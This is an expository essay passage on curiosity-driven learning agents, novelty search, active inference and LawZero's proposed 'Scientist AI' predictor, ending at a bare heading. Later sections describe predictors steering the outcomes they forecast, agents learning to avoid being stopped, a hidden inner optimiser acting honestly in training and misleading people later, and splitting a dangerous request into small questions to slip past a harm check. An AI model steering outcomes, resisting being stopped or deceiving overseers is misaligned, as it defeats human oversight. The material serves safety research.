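$$r_{\text{error}} = -\ln p(x) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{progress}} = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}$$

- $p(x)$ is the probability that the predictor gave to what the agent then observed.
- $L_{\text{before}}$ and $L_{\text{after}}$ are the predictor's average losses on observations of that kind, before and after it learns from them.

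A fair coin shows the difference. The best possible predictor gives heads a probability of one half, so its loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, on every flip. The error reward therefore stays at 0.69 per flip forever, although there is nothing left to learn. A predictor that starts by giving heads a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 1.20 nats, which falls to 0.69 as it learns that the coin is fair. The progress reward adds up to the difference, 0.51 nats, and then drops to zero.

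Unlike the coin, a lamp that strictly alternates between on and off can be predicted perfectly. A predictor that starts by guessing has a loss of 0.69 nats, which falls to zero once it learns the pattern, and then both rewards stop. So an agent rewarded for prediction error will keep watching the coin even after it has learned all it can about both the lamp and the coin. Researchers call this the **noisy-television problem**, after an imagined agent that never leaves a screen full of static.

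An agent rewarded for improving its predictions loses interest in static, and also in a permanently dark room. As Schmidhuber explains, nobody can learn to predict static, and there is almost nothing to learn about the darkness. But how much an agent can improve depends on how it learns. The digits of π look random to a simple statistical predictor, although a short program generates all of them. An agent using that predictor would lose interest in π as quickly as in coin flips, and would miss a regularity that a better learner could find.

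Schmidhuber also describes progress as compression. Someone who knows Newton's law of gravity can record the paths of many falling apples in far fewer bits than someone who doesn't, and a discovery is a large saving of this kind. In a 1995 version, the reward was how far an observation shifted the predictor's probabilities. Schmidhuber extends the idea to music, jokes and the grin of a person learning to juggle. These explanations are hard to test, because one can nearly always name a pattern the audience has just noticed.

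### A curiosity module

Prediction error is much easier to calculate than progress, and it became the usual choice. The difficulty is deciding what the agent should predict. An agent that tries to predict every pixel of a tree in a breeze will make errors about the leaves forever. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, wanted their agent to care only about things that it could affect or that could affect it. Their module has three parts:

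1. An encoder turns each image $s$ into a list of 288 numbers, its features $\phi(s)$.
2. An inverse model looks at the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts the encoder to make this guess more accurate. Leaves don't help to identify the action, so the encoder has no reason to represent them.
3. A forward model takes the present features and the action, and predicts the next features.

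The error of the forward model is the reward:

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$ is the prediction, $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the encoder's output for the next image, and $\eta$ scales the reward. The double bars mean that we square the error in each feature and add up the squares. If $\eta$ is 1 and the module is wrong by 2 about one feature and right about the rest, the agent gets a reward of 2.

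In one test, agents explored a nine-room maze from the shooting game *Doom*, where the only task reward was for finding a vest. Starting in a room about 270 steps away, an agent without curiosity never learned to find the vest, while an agent with the curiosity module learned to find it every time, even when Pathak and colleagues filled 40% of its view with static. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two runs out of three, and an agent that tried to predict raw pixels always failed.

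In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent received no task reward. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because an agent that dies early sees only scenery it can already predict. It got stuck at a pit that takes 15 to 20 key presses in the right order to cross, with no hint that anything lay beyond it. The box with 20 switches is hard for the same reason, and a curious agent would not open it either, because it would soon predict correctly that flicking switches does nothing.

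Training on curiosity alone can also make an agent lose a skill. When Pathak and colleagues moved an agent from the first level to the third without further training, it covered an average distance of 319. After more training on the third level, with curiosity as the only reward, it covered 97. They compare this to boredom, because the agent had reached a point it couldn't pass and had learned to predict everything before it, so it got almost no reward and its policy gradually got worse.

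### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran the first large test of curiosity alone in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the game scores only to evaluate the agents. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it reveals a lot about the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent that gets +1 for every moment it stays alive will score well without any other reward.

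The curious agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games when they used features from an inverse model, and in 70% when they used features from an untrained network. In a larger training run on *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated ant began to move in a way that resembled walking.

Curious agents did well at Breakout because hitting bricks makes new and less predictable patterns. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers keep players interested by leading them from one new thing to the next, so that novelty and points often coincide. Much of the agents' success may therefore be due to the designers. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, however, the agents did worse than random play.

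Pong separates curiosity from winning even more clearly. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they broke the program running the game. A player who wanted to win would have tried to end the rallies. An observer would predict these agents better by attributing to them the goal of keeping the ball moving, though nobody had given them that goal.

The agents also learned to stay alive, although Burda and colleagues had not rewarded survival and had removed the signal that marks death as the end of an episode. Dying sent the agents back to the start of the game, which they could already predict, so it reduced their future reward. An agent can thus acquire a reason to avoid being stopped even when its reward doesn't favour any particular outcome in the world.

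### Putting a television in the maze

Burda and colleagues didn't see the noisy-television problem in the games, so they created it in a maze by adding a television and an action that let the agent switch to a random channel. The agent then took far longer to learn to reach the end of the maze, though it sometimes succeeded eventually.

Features from an inverse model didn't solve the problem. They had filtered out the static in *Doom* because it was unrelated to the agent's actions. But a change of channel indicates that the agent pressed the button, so training encourages the encoder to represent the screen.

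A reward for progress should avoid the trap, but in 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a practical way to calculate one. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, do it with two networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other estimates how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

where $g(o_t, a_t)$ is the second network's estimate for observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the first network's present error, both on a logarithmic scale. For static, the error is about as large after an update as before it, so the two terms cancel on average. Hou and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of the noise, that the reward is zero exactly when the agent has gained no information.

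In one of their tests, an agent drove a car in a valley. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 combinations and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

| Reward | Visited without noise | Visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, with features from an inverse model | 90.9% | 12.8% |
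| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Noise hurt the learning-progress reward least, but without noise this reward led to less exploration than the others. The choice of reward therefore depends on how much of the world is random, which the agent can't know before it explores. Hou and colleagues still call robust exploration an open problem, and *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) notes that researchers have not settled what counts as progress. It proposes measuring how the predictor's parameters change instead of how much its predictions improve.

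### Does curiosity build a useful world model?

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the knowledge an agent gains by exploring helps it later. The paper compares 24 intrinsic rewards in three families. Curiosity rewards are given for error, uncertainty or progress in the agent's predictions. Entropy rewards are given for visiting rarely seen situations, even ones the agent could have predicted. Competency rewards are given for actions that lead to reliably different results.

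Each agent explored for its intrinsic reward and built a world model from what it saw. A separate part of the program learned which situations earn task reward and practised the task inside the world model, but did not influence the exploration. Curiosity was the strongest family of intrinsic rewards overall. On 25 tasks of controlling a simulated body, many methods did as well as agents trained on the task. In Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, the best method reached 51% of the performance of agents trained on the task, and many entropy and competency methods were no better than random exploration.

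After further practice on Craftax, the best agent was one with a reward called Never Give Up, which multiplies how new an observation is compared with recent ones by how new it is compared with everything the agent has seen. It scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. However, the curious agent had already explored for 5 million steps, so it used more experience in total. Exploring first is still useful if one period of exploration can serve many tasks, or if practice on the task is hard to get.

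This is good evidence for Hawkins's idea that a system learns a model first and finds uses for it afterwards. The ranking of the drives changed with the environment and with how the agent represented what it saw, so the evidence doesn't show that any one drive is the right one. Plain prediction error, one of the simplest rewards, often did as well as more elaborate ones.

### Are language-model agents curious?

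Today's language-model agents explore websites, programs and scientific questions, but Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) that they don't do so out of curiosity. They say a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve these predictions from what it observes, choose actions partly for what they will teach it, and keep what it has learned after the observations have left its context. To be curious in an open-ended way, it must also choose its own questions.

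Suppose two agents are studying a new material. One thinks up many hypotheses and tests them in no particular order. The other looks for an experiment whose result would help it choose between its hypotheses, runs it, and revises them before choosing the next experiment. Amayuelas and colleagues would call only the second agent curious. This distinction seems useful, and they mention a system called WorldLLM that comes close to being curious in this sense, since it tests and revises written hypotheses about its environment. They also require a curious agent to have lasting memory, which seems too strict because a person who can't form new memories can still be curious.

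*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) found that agents often ignore the solution to a task when they come across it in their environment. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in about 80% of runs and used it in at most half of those. In AppWorld, another set of tasks, they saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution in more than 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%.

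An agent might also leave such a command alone because its training discouraged cheating, so these figures don't measure curiosity alone. But Engländer found that agents did best on the ordinary versions of the tests under the settings that made them use the most discoveries, which suggests that the agents were missing useful information. If so, these systems became very capable with rather little curiosity of their own. This was possible because people had already explored a great deal and written down what they found.

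### Searching for novelty instead of the objective

Curiosity can also guide a search in which no individual agent is curious. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved small neural networks to steer a robot through a maze. An evolutionary search normally scores each network on its performance, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. The obvious score here is how close the robot finishes to the exit.

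That score can mislead the search. If a dead end lies just beside the exit, robots that drive into it score well, and every small change that leads them out again makes the score worse. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, from which people can escape only by first pushing their fingers further in. Their alternative, **novelty search**, ignores the exit and scores each robot by how different its behaviour is from what earlier robots did:

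$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

- $x$ is the robot's behaviour, which in this experiment is just the place where it finished.
- $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours among the current robots and an archive of past ones.
- $\text{dist}$ measures how far apart two behaviours are.

If $k$ is 3 and the distances are 2, 4 and 6, the robot's novelty is 4. A robot that finishes in a corner where many others have finished scores close to zero.

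They ran each kind of search 40 times on each of two mazes.

| Search | Easier maze | Harder maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 runs solved | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random selection | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, and the search for the exit needed about 56,000. On the harder one, searching for the exit worked no better than selecting robots at random. Lehman and Stanley also found that novelty search evolved two-legged robots that walked further than those from a search that rewarded walking. At first, a robot can only do something new by falling over in a different way, but once the search has found enough kinds of fall, a robot has to take some steps to do anything new.

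These experiments refute the idea that the best way to reach an objective is always to reward progress towards it. But their success depends on a good choice of what counts as different. A walled maze has a limited number of places to finish, including the exit, so a search that keeps reaching new places will get there. If the researchers had compared the exact movements of the wheels instead, the search could have kept finding new ways to drive into the same wall almost indefinitely. With the box of 20 switches, a search for new outcomes would get no guidance from failed attempts, because every wrong setting leaves the box shut.

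The objective also still played a part. Somebody had to check whether a robot had reached the exit, or the search would have continued after finding a solution. The robots also had sensors that indicated the direction of the exit. The successful ones usually drove directly to it, so they looked as if they were trying to get there, even though the search did not select robots for reaching the exit.

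### Active inference and the dark room

Curious agents look for surprise, but according to neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy theory, living things try to avoid it. The theory starts from the fact that an animal can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. Being on land, for example, is a very improbable state for a fish. An animal can reduce its surprise by changing its beliefs to fit what it senses, or by acting so that it senses what it expected.

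The obvious objection to the idea that animals act to avoid surprise is the **dark room** problem. Such an animal should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen, but real animals get hungry and leave.

Friston's reply is that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and most animals don't expect to sit in the dark without food. For an animal whose model of itself includes regular meals, an empty stomach is surprising, and so is a life in a dark room. Friston's theory of action, **active inference**, adds that animals also act to find things out. In its usual form, an agent chooses the plan $a$ with the lowest expected free energy:

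$$G(a) = -\,I(a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(o)\big]$$

- $I(a)$ is the information that the agent expects to gain about the state of the world, in nats.
- $p(o)$ is the probability that the agent's preferences give to an observation $o$. The better it likes an observation, the higher the probability.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the observations that the plan might lead to.

The agent accepts surprise now if it learns something from it, and avoids observations that don't fit its preferences. Suppose an animal can stay in a dark room or go outside, where it has an even chance of finding food. If it goes out, it also learns whether there is food, and so gains $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, of information. Its choice then depends on its preferences.

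| Preferred probabilities of darkness, food and no food | $G$ if it stays | $G$ if it goes out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09 | 4.61 | 0.56 |
| One third each | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The first animal goes out mainly because it would much rather see food than darkness. The second goes out only to learn whether there is food. Once it knows, going out and staying in both score 1.10, so it has no reason to leave again. The third never leaves the dark.

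Friston's reply therefore shows that the theory doesn't imply that every animal will end up in a dark room. But a preference for something else keeps an animal out in the long run, and the theory doesn't explain where that preference comes from. Evolution is a plausible source, since ancestors that were content in the dark without food left few descendants.

### Are preferences goals under another name?

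Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) answer this question fairly directly in *Active Inference*, a paper Friston co-wrote. In their account, the agent has no reward function, and its preferences are probabilities of observations. But they call these preferences "desire-like" and distinguish them from beliefs. An agent can believe it is in one situation while desiring an observation it hasn't yet had, and it acts to get that observation.

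The difference from reward also looks small mathematically. If we call $\ln p(o)$ the reward for an observation, the second part of the formula amounts to maximising expected reward. We can also convert rewards into preferences. If checkmate earns a reward 3 higher than any other result, we make it about 20 times as probable in the agent's preferences, since $e^3$ is about 20. This answers the objection in "Reward is Enough" that nobody can direct the minimisation of surprise at a checkmate, but only by building checkmate in as a goal.

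Preferences also don't behave like ordinary predictions. An agent that predicts food and keeps finding none should change its prediction. If preferences changed in the same way, an animal that often got electric shocks would come to prefer them. A preference has to persist despite contrary evidence so that the animal will change the world instead. Wilson and colleagues make the same point using philosophers' distinction between beliefs, which are supposed to fit the world, and desires, which the world is supposed to be made to fit.

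So preferences in active inference are represented goals. Writing them as probabilities helps by putting information and preferred outcomes on one scale, so nobody has to add a separate bonus for exploring. But this doesn't show that prediction can replace goals. Wilson and colleagues also say that an active inference agent is always rational given its model, and that any odd behaviour must come from mistaken beliefs or unusual preferences. That claim protects the theory from counterexamples, just as inventing a reward to fit whatever an animal does protects a theory based on reward.

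### Is curiosity a goal?

The information-seeking part of active inference is harder to classify, because it doesn't specify any outcome that the agent prefers. An old idea in philosophy is that a curious creature wants knowledge for its own sake. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) defends this idea and applies it to animals as well as people.

The evidence for curiosity in animals is strong. In one experiment, rats that had gone 24 hours without food came back to a cage with fresh bedding and explored the bedding before they ate. Rats will also cross a floor that gives them painful shocks to reach a new area, even when they are neither hungry nor thirsty. Rhesus monkeys learned to open a six-part mechanical puzzle that plainly had no food in it, and others gave up some juice to learn the result of a gamble they couldn't influence. Octopuses handled plastic toys just as often when they were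 full as when they were hungry, so they probably hadn't mistaken the toys for food.

These behaviours can be useful later. Researchers used a noisy remote-controlled car to chase rats around an arena, and only the rats that had grown up with toys and tunnels found the hidden way out within three minutes. But the rats had not played with their toys to prepare for this escape. Nagel argues that curiosity makes knowledge an aim in itself, whereas animals without curiosity might gain knowledge only while looking for food.

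The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects that an animal can't desire knowledge if it has no concept of knowledge. Nagel answers that it needs only to feel surprise. Animals learn when events violate their expectations, so an animal with an appetite for surprise will in practice gain knowledge. Similarly, a hungry animal can seek nourishment without knowing what nourishment is.

The distinction between a signal and its purpose describes the noisy television problem well. Sweetness usually indicates sugar, but an artificial sweetener tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. Similarly, static gives an agent rewarded for prediction error the signal without the knowledge. Nagel points out that static doesn't surprise an animal in the ordinary sense, because the animal had no particular expectation about the next frame, whereas the formula $-\ln p(x)$ assigns a high surprise value to every frame.

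An intrinsic reward is a reward in the mathematical sense, but it favours no fixed state of the world, because the same sight can earn a large reward today and none tomorrow. However, if we count the agent's knowledge as part of the state, curiosity does favour an increase in that knowledge.

Curiosity is therefore best understood as a goal about the agent's own knowledge, though not every curious system represents that goal. The policy of Pathak and colleagues' agent may consist of habits, such as walking down corridors, that training strengthened because they led to prediction errors. An agent that compares possible experiments by how much it would learn from each does represent the goal.

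Curious agents are poor evidence that intelligence can exist without goals. They do show that an agent can acquire reusable skills and knowledge without a goal set by a task. But *Is this machine playing?* (2026) notes that an engineer has still decided what counts as progress, whether that is error, novelty or something else.

Counting these results as support for the reward-is-enough hypothesis would weaken it, even though the agents did maximise a reward. The hypothesis says that abilities come from rewards nobody designed to elicit them, whereas a curiosity reward is designed to make the agent learn. Supporters have a better argument in Schmidhuber, who thinks that a sufficiently general learner would discover by itself that curiosity helps it get other rewards. If he is right, engineers build curiosity in only to save computation, possibly an enormous amount of it.

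Like most goals, even one that concerns only knowledge could give a capable agent reasons to seek computing power, and also access to places it hasn't seen. If the agent's only reward is for learning, it has no reason to care what its experiments break. Schmidhuber explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat".

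## A predictor with no stake in what its answers cause

A curious agent may break things to find out what happens. A system trained only to explain existing records has no such reason to interfere with the world, and some researchers hope to build very capable systems of this kind that have no goals. But a predictor's answers can change the events it predicts. If developers then select it for accuracy, it can end up steering those events, even though its only task was to predict them.

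### How accuracy can favour a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a daily forecast of the chance of a run on a bank where its readers keep money. A forecast of 99% frightens so many of them that a run becomes 99% likely, while a forecast of 30% leaves the probability at 30%. The newspaper could honestly publish either forecast, because each gives the true probability once people have read it.

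They don't score equally well, however. With the loss used for language models, the expected losses are

$$-0.99 \ln 0.99 - 0.01 \ln 0.01 \approx 0.06 \qquad\qquad -0.3 \ln 0.3 - 0.7 \ln 0.7 \approx 0.61$$

The alarming forecast has about a tenth of the loss because it makes the outcome nearly certain. If the newspaper tries many forecasters and keeps the ones that are most accurate after publication, it will tend to keep those that cause runs. This can happen even if none of the forecasters wants a run or understands banking.

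Training the forecasters on last year's records avoids this, because a forecast for 3 March can't change what already happened that day. A language model can't influence its training text for the same reason. A forecaster can learn from these records that alarming forecasts cause runs, but it gains nothing by causing one.

The general problem is worse than a choice between two honest forecasts, because when forecasts affect outcomes, the one with the best expected score is usually not honest. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Suppose publishing a forecast of $p$ makes the probability of a run 30% plus half of $p$. The only honest forecast is 60%, which makes a run 60% likely and has an expected log loss of 0.67. A forecast of 82% makes a run 71% likely and has an expected log loss of 0.64,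 so selecting forecasters by their accuracy after publication favours one that exaggerates the risk.

Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as one likes to an honest one, but these rules must penalize the same error enormously more at some probabilities than at others. They proved that no rule can do this for questions with three or more possible answers.

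A more promising method is to choose the forecast while holding the probabilities of the outcomes fixed, publish it, see how the probabilities have changed, and repeat. In the last example, a first forecast of zero leaves the chance of a run at 30%. Forecasting 30% raises it to 45%, forecasting 45% raises it to 52.5%, and the forecasts approach 60%, where the forecast equals the chance of a run it produces.

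This method removes the predictor's incentive to steer outcomes, but its forecasts still influence them. In a bank example that Oesterheld and colleagues constructed, the honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper repeats the procedure, it ends up at 10% from any starting forecast below 60% and at 90% from any above. The forecasts may therefore make a run very likely, but only because the first one was above 60%.

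### How selection can bring the incentive back

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether training methods lead a program to make future data easier to predict when it can. In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that were zero on average, so the best guess for each was zero. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for the second number, the first became perfectly predictable on the next step.

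With ordinary training, the program almost never learned to make this bad guess. Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large groups trained this way often learned to make it. The loss hadn't changed, but selection between copies also depended on benefits that came later.

A second test showed that steering doesn't always require this extra selection. A program meant to maximise only its immediate reward had the option of giving up some of that reward to improve its situation on the next step. In three of five runs with one common learning method, the program kept taking that option. It was generating its own data and usually repeated its previous choice, so the method credited the present choice with benefits that the previous one had caused.

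If a company trains a model on fixed records but releases whichever version does best with live users, it adds the same kind of selection as in the first test. So to keep a predictor from having a stake in its effects, developers have to control both the loss and how they choose between versions.

### The Scientist AI

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a predictor under such controls. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) first proposed this "Scientist AI" as an alternative to AI agents and a check on them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for its safety.

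A model that learns to continue human text may also learn to imitate human drives, so LawZero's plan starts with a program that would rewrite the text before training. The program would turn an ordinary sentence into a record that somebody said it, with the source and date. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements would appear as plain facts. In an example from *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though the claim itself is false.

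The predictor then has to estimate whether the claim itself is true. Suppose half of all new drugs for some disease work. If manufacturers claim success for 95% of the drugs that work and 90% of those that don't, a manufacturer's claim raises the probability that a drug works from 50% to only 51%. If independent trials report a benefit for 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't, a favourable report raises that probability to 94%.

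This could correct a serious fault of base models, which get the lowest loss on a popular myth by repeating it. A Scientist AI could predict that people will repeat the myth and still give it a low probability when someone asks whether it is true. But outside science and mathematics, the data would contain few plain facts, so the predictor might learn to take "X" to mean "people say X". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the right meaning because one fact about the world can explain many people's statements at once, but they treat this as an assumption to test.

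The target of training is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that result from updating a set of starting beliefs on all the data:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

- $y$ is the statement in question, and $x$ is whatever the user asks the predictor to take as given.
- $D_n$ is the fixed collection of $n$ records.
- $P_0$ is the prior, which gives more probability to simpler accounts of how the world works.
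- $P_n$ is the posterior, which the trained network approximates because nobody can calculate it exactly.

The right answer to every question therefore depends only on the prior and the data. If two theories fit the data equally well, the posterior divides its probability between them according to the prior. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that such a system, unlike a curious agent, has no drive to run an experiment that would decide between the theories.

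### What consequence invariance rules out

A training process has consequence invariance if it never selects a predictor for what its answers cause once deployed. This rules out rewarding answers that users like and choosing between versions by their errors after release. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of a predictor making its own forecasts come true with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to forecast the World Cup accurately. The player can do so by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly.

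Under this rule, the predictor can still learn about consequences. Training can penalise it for a wrong answer about how likely a run is if the newspaper publishes a forecast of 99%, but can't reward it for making the run happen. A record of what happened after publication can go into the data for a new training run, but nobody may use it to decide which existing version of the predictor to keep.

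Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. They consider every swap of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. A consequence-invariant training process treats two predictors the same if they differ only by such a swap, so it can't favour one of two equally probable futures over the other.

In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and forecasts influence each step. The setup stays the same if left and right are swapped. If the predictor has this symmetry too, any pull it exerts towards +5 from one position must come with an equal pull towards −5 from the mirror-image position, so it can't guide the marker to +5 from every starting point. It could still guide the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image.

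The mathematical property therefore protects against steering only between futures that have the required symmetry. A bank run and a quiet day at the bank lack that symmetry, so most of the protection in that case probably comes from the rule against rewarding the predictor for what its answers cause. Bengio and colleagues say that the exact relationship between the rule and the mathematical definition still needs work.

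### Putting the actions in separate code

In LawZero's design, a separate program called the scaffold chooses between the two honest forecasts about the bank, using criteria that people have written down and can inspect. It could publish the forecast that leads to less harm, or publish nothing. It would also handle any searches or other actions. So the complete system takes consequences into account, but through a goal that people can read and change.

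Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure will produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure will lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the figure.

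The comparison uses log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds by about 3.7. The scaffold withholds any answer that raises the log-odds by at least a chosen threshold. This limits the risk added by each answer, but not necessarily the risk added by all of them together. A user could split a dangerous project into fifty questions that each add very little risk. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that designers must separately check or assume that the whole series of answers is safe.

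The check is also only as reliable as the predictor's answers about situations that never occurred, such as what would have happened if the newspaper had published a different number. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem.

### The safety bound

A network far from the posterior might give low estimates of harm in just the cases where they do damage, and training could pass through such a network or stop at one. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the scaffold's checks would raise the log-odds of a specified harmful event by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering anything. They proved that, at any point in training,

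$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

We can understand the two terms by imagining all the predictors that random initialisation could produce, sorted into narrow bands by how far their answers are from the posterior.

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within any band.

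If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous within each band, and training multiplies this fraction by at most 1,000, then the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof is short. Before training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$. Training multiplies that fraction by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$, so afterwards it is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it has the same upper bound. The main question is therefore whether $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are small.

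| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound follows once $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits the increase in every band | Proved |
| The posterior is itself consequence-invariant | Proved |
| $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small | Argued informally and with further assumptions |
| $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small | Argued informally and with further assumptions |
| The posterior would be safe behind the scaffold's checks | Assumed |
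| Training gets close to the posterior | Assumed |
| A program can separate claims from facts well enough | Assumed |

The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small relies on consequence invariance. Training moves the network towards accurate answers and contains no signal favouring the dangerous ones, so it should increase the share of dangerous answers only by coincidence.

The argument about $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause serious harm, it would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, independently of the others, only one predictor in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000.

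Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because one false generalisation can produce thousands of them. A predictor that has wrongly learned that flattering lonely people is harmless would approve it every time. If one in a thousand predictors in some band had a flaw like this, and the flaw was enough to cause the harm, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least one in a thousand. The paper's appendix allows for correlated errors, but it has to assume that dangerous patterns of error are still extremely rare.

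Either number would also be hard to measure. Networks with random parameters almost never predict well, so generating networks at random and testing them can't reveal what fraction of good predictors is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors in narrow bands. Finding many would refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not establish it.

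The bound doesn't cover mistakes that happen to cause harm, people who misuse a good predictor, or agents built from one. It also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so it can miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) accordingly describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

### No working system yet

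LawZero has not published a test of a working Scientist AI. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the program that rewrites the data but gives no completed algorithm for it. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed two papers about the proposal and an experiment on whether existing language models can detect changes to their own internal activity.

In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Bengio described two kinds of planned experiment. One would train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would further train existing open models to behave more like a Scientist AI, which would be quicker but lose the mathematical guarantees. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model that could compete with the best would cost billions.

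Bengio also thinks the design might be more capable than current models, because a system that understands causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin doubted this, arguing that companies would be investing more in the design if it were true. Bengio replied that companies were too absorbed in short-term competition and had not yet seen the mathematics. Until somebody compares the design with current models, there is little reason to believe it would be either better or much worse.

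### Could a goal arise inside the network?

A network trained only to predict could still contain something that pursues a goal. To predict a strong chess player's moves, for example, it might learn to search for good moves. An internal search process like this, often called an inner optimiser, might come to aim at something in the world, such as keeping the network in use. Because training would change it if it answered inaccurately, it could behave exactly like an honest predictor during training and mislead people later.

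*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that Scientist AI would run into the same kind of alignment failures as agents. An inner optimiser could cause these failures even if developers followed LawZero's rules perfectly.

Bengio and colleagues have several replies. Training never rewards such an aim, so it could arise only by accident. To cause serious harm, the optimiser would have to give false answers to many questions about safety, and training would include such questions and penalise false answers. The system would also have to state its reasons in ordinary language, as hypotheses that must be consistent with one another and whose probabilities the predictor estimates. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running plan harder to carry out.

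The best of these replies is that the predictor isn't rewarded for outcomes, which removes an obvious source of unwanted goals. One could add that a goal about the world, such as staying in use, takes up part of the network without improving its predictions, whereas searching for chess moves helps it predict chess players.

The penalty for false answers is less reassuring. In the theorem, the loss measures the distance from the posterior over the whole range of questions. Nobody can calculate this, so real training uses a sample of questions and an estimate of the loss. An optimiser that lied only about questions unlike those in the sample would not increase this estimate. The lack of memory doesn't prevent coordination either, since a network that follows the same rule every time can give a thousand matching false answers without remembering any of them.

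Bengio and colleagues accept that the network might hold beliefs that never appear in its stated reasons, and they rely on the bound to argue that a dangerous optimiser is improbable. Their answer to this objection is therefore only as strong as the case that $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are small.

A related worry is that a good model of the world must include models of deceptive people. This seems less serious because a system can predict people's aims without sharing them. If the posterior assigned a high probability to a hidden schemer, the estimates of harm would rise and the scaffold would withhold more answers.

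### Does hard thinking require choices?

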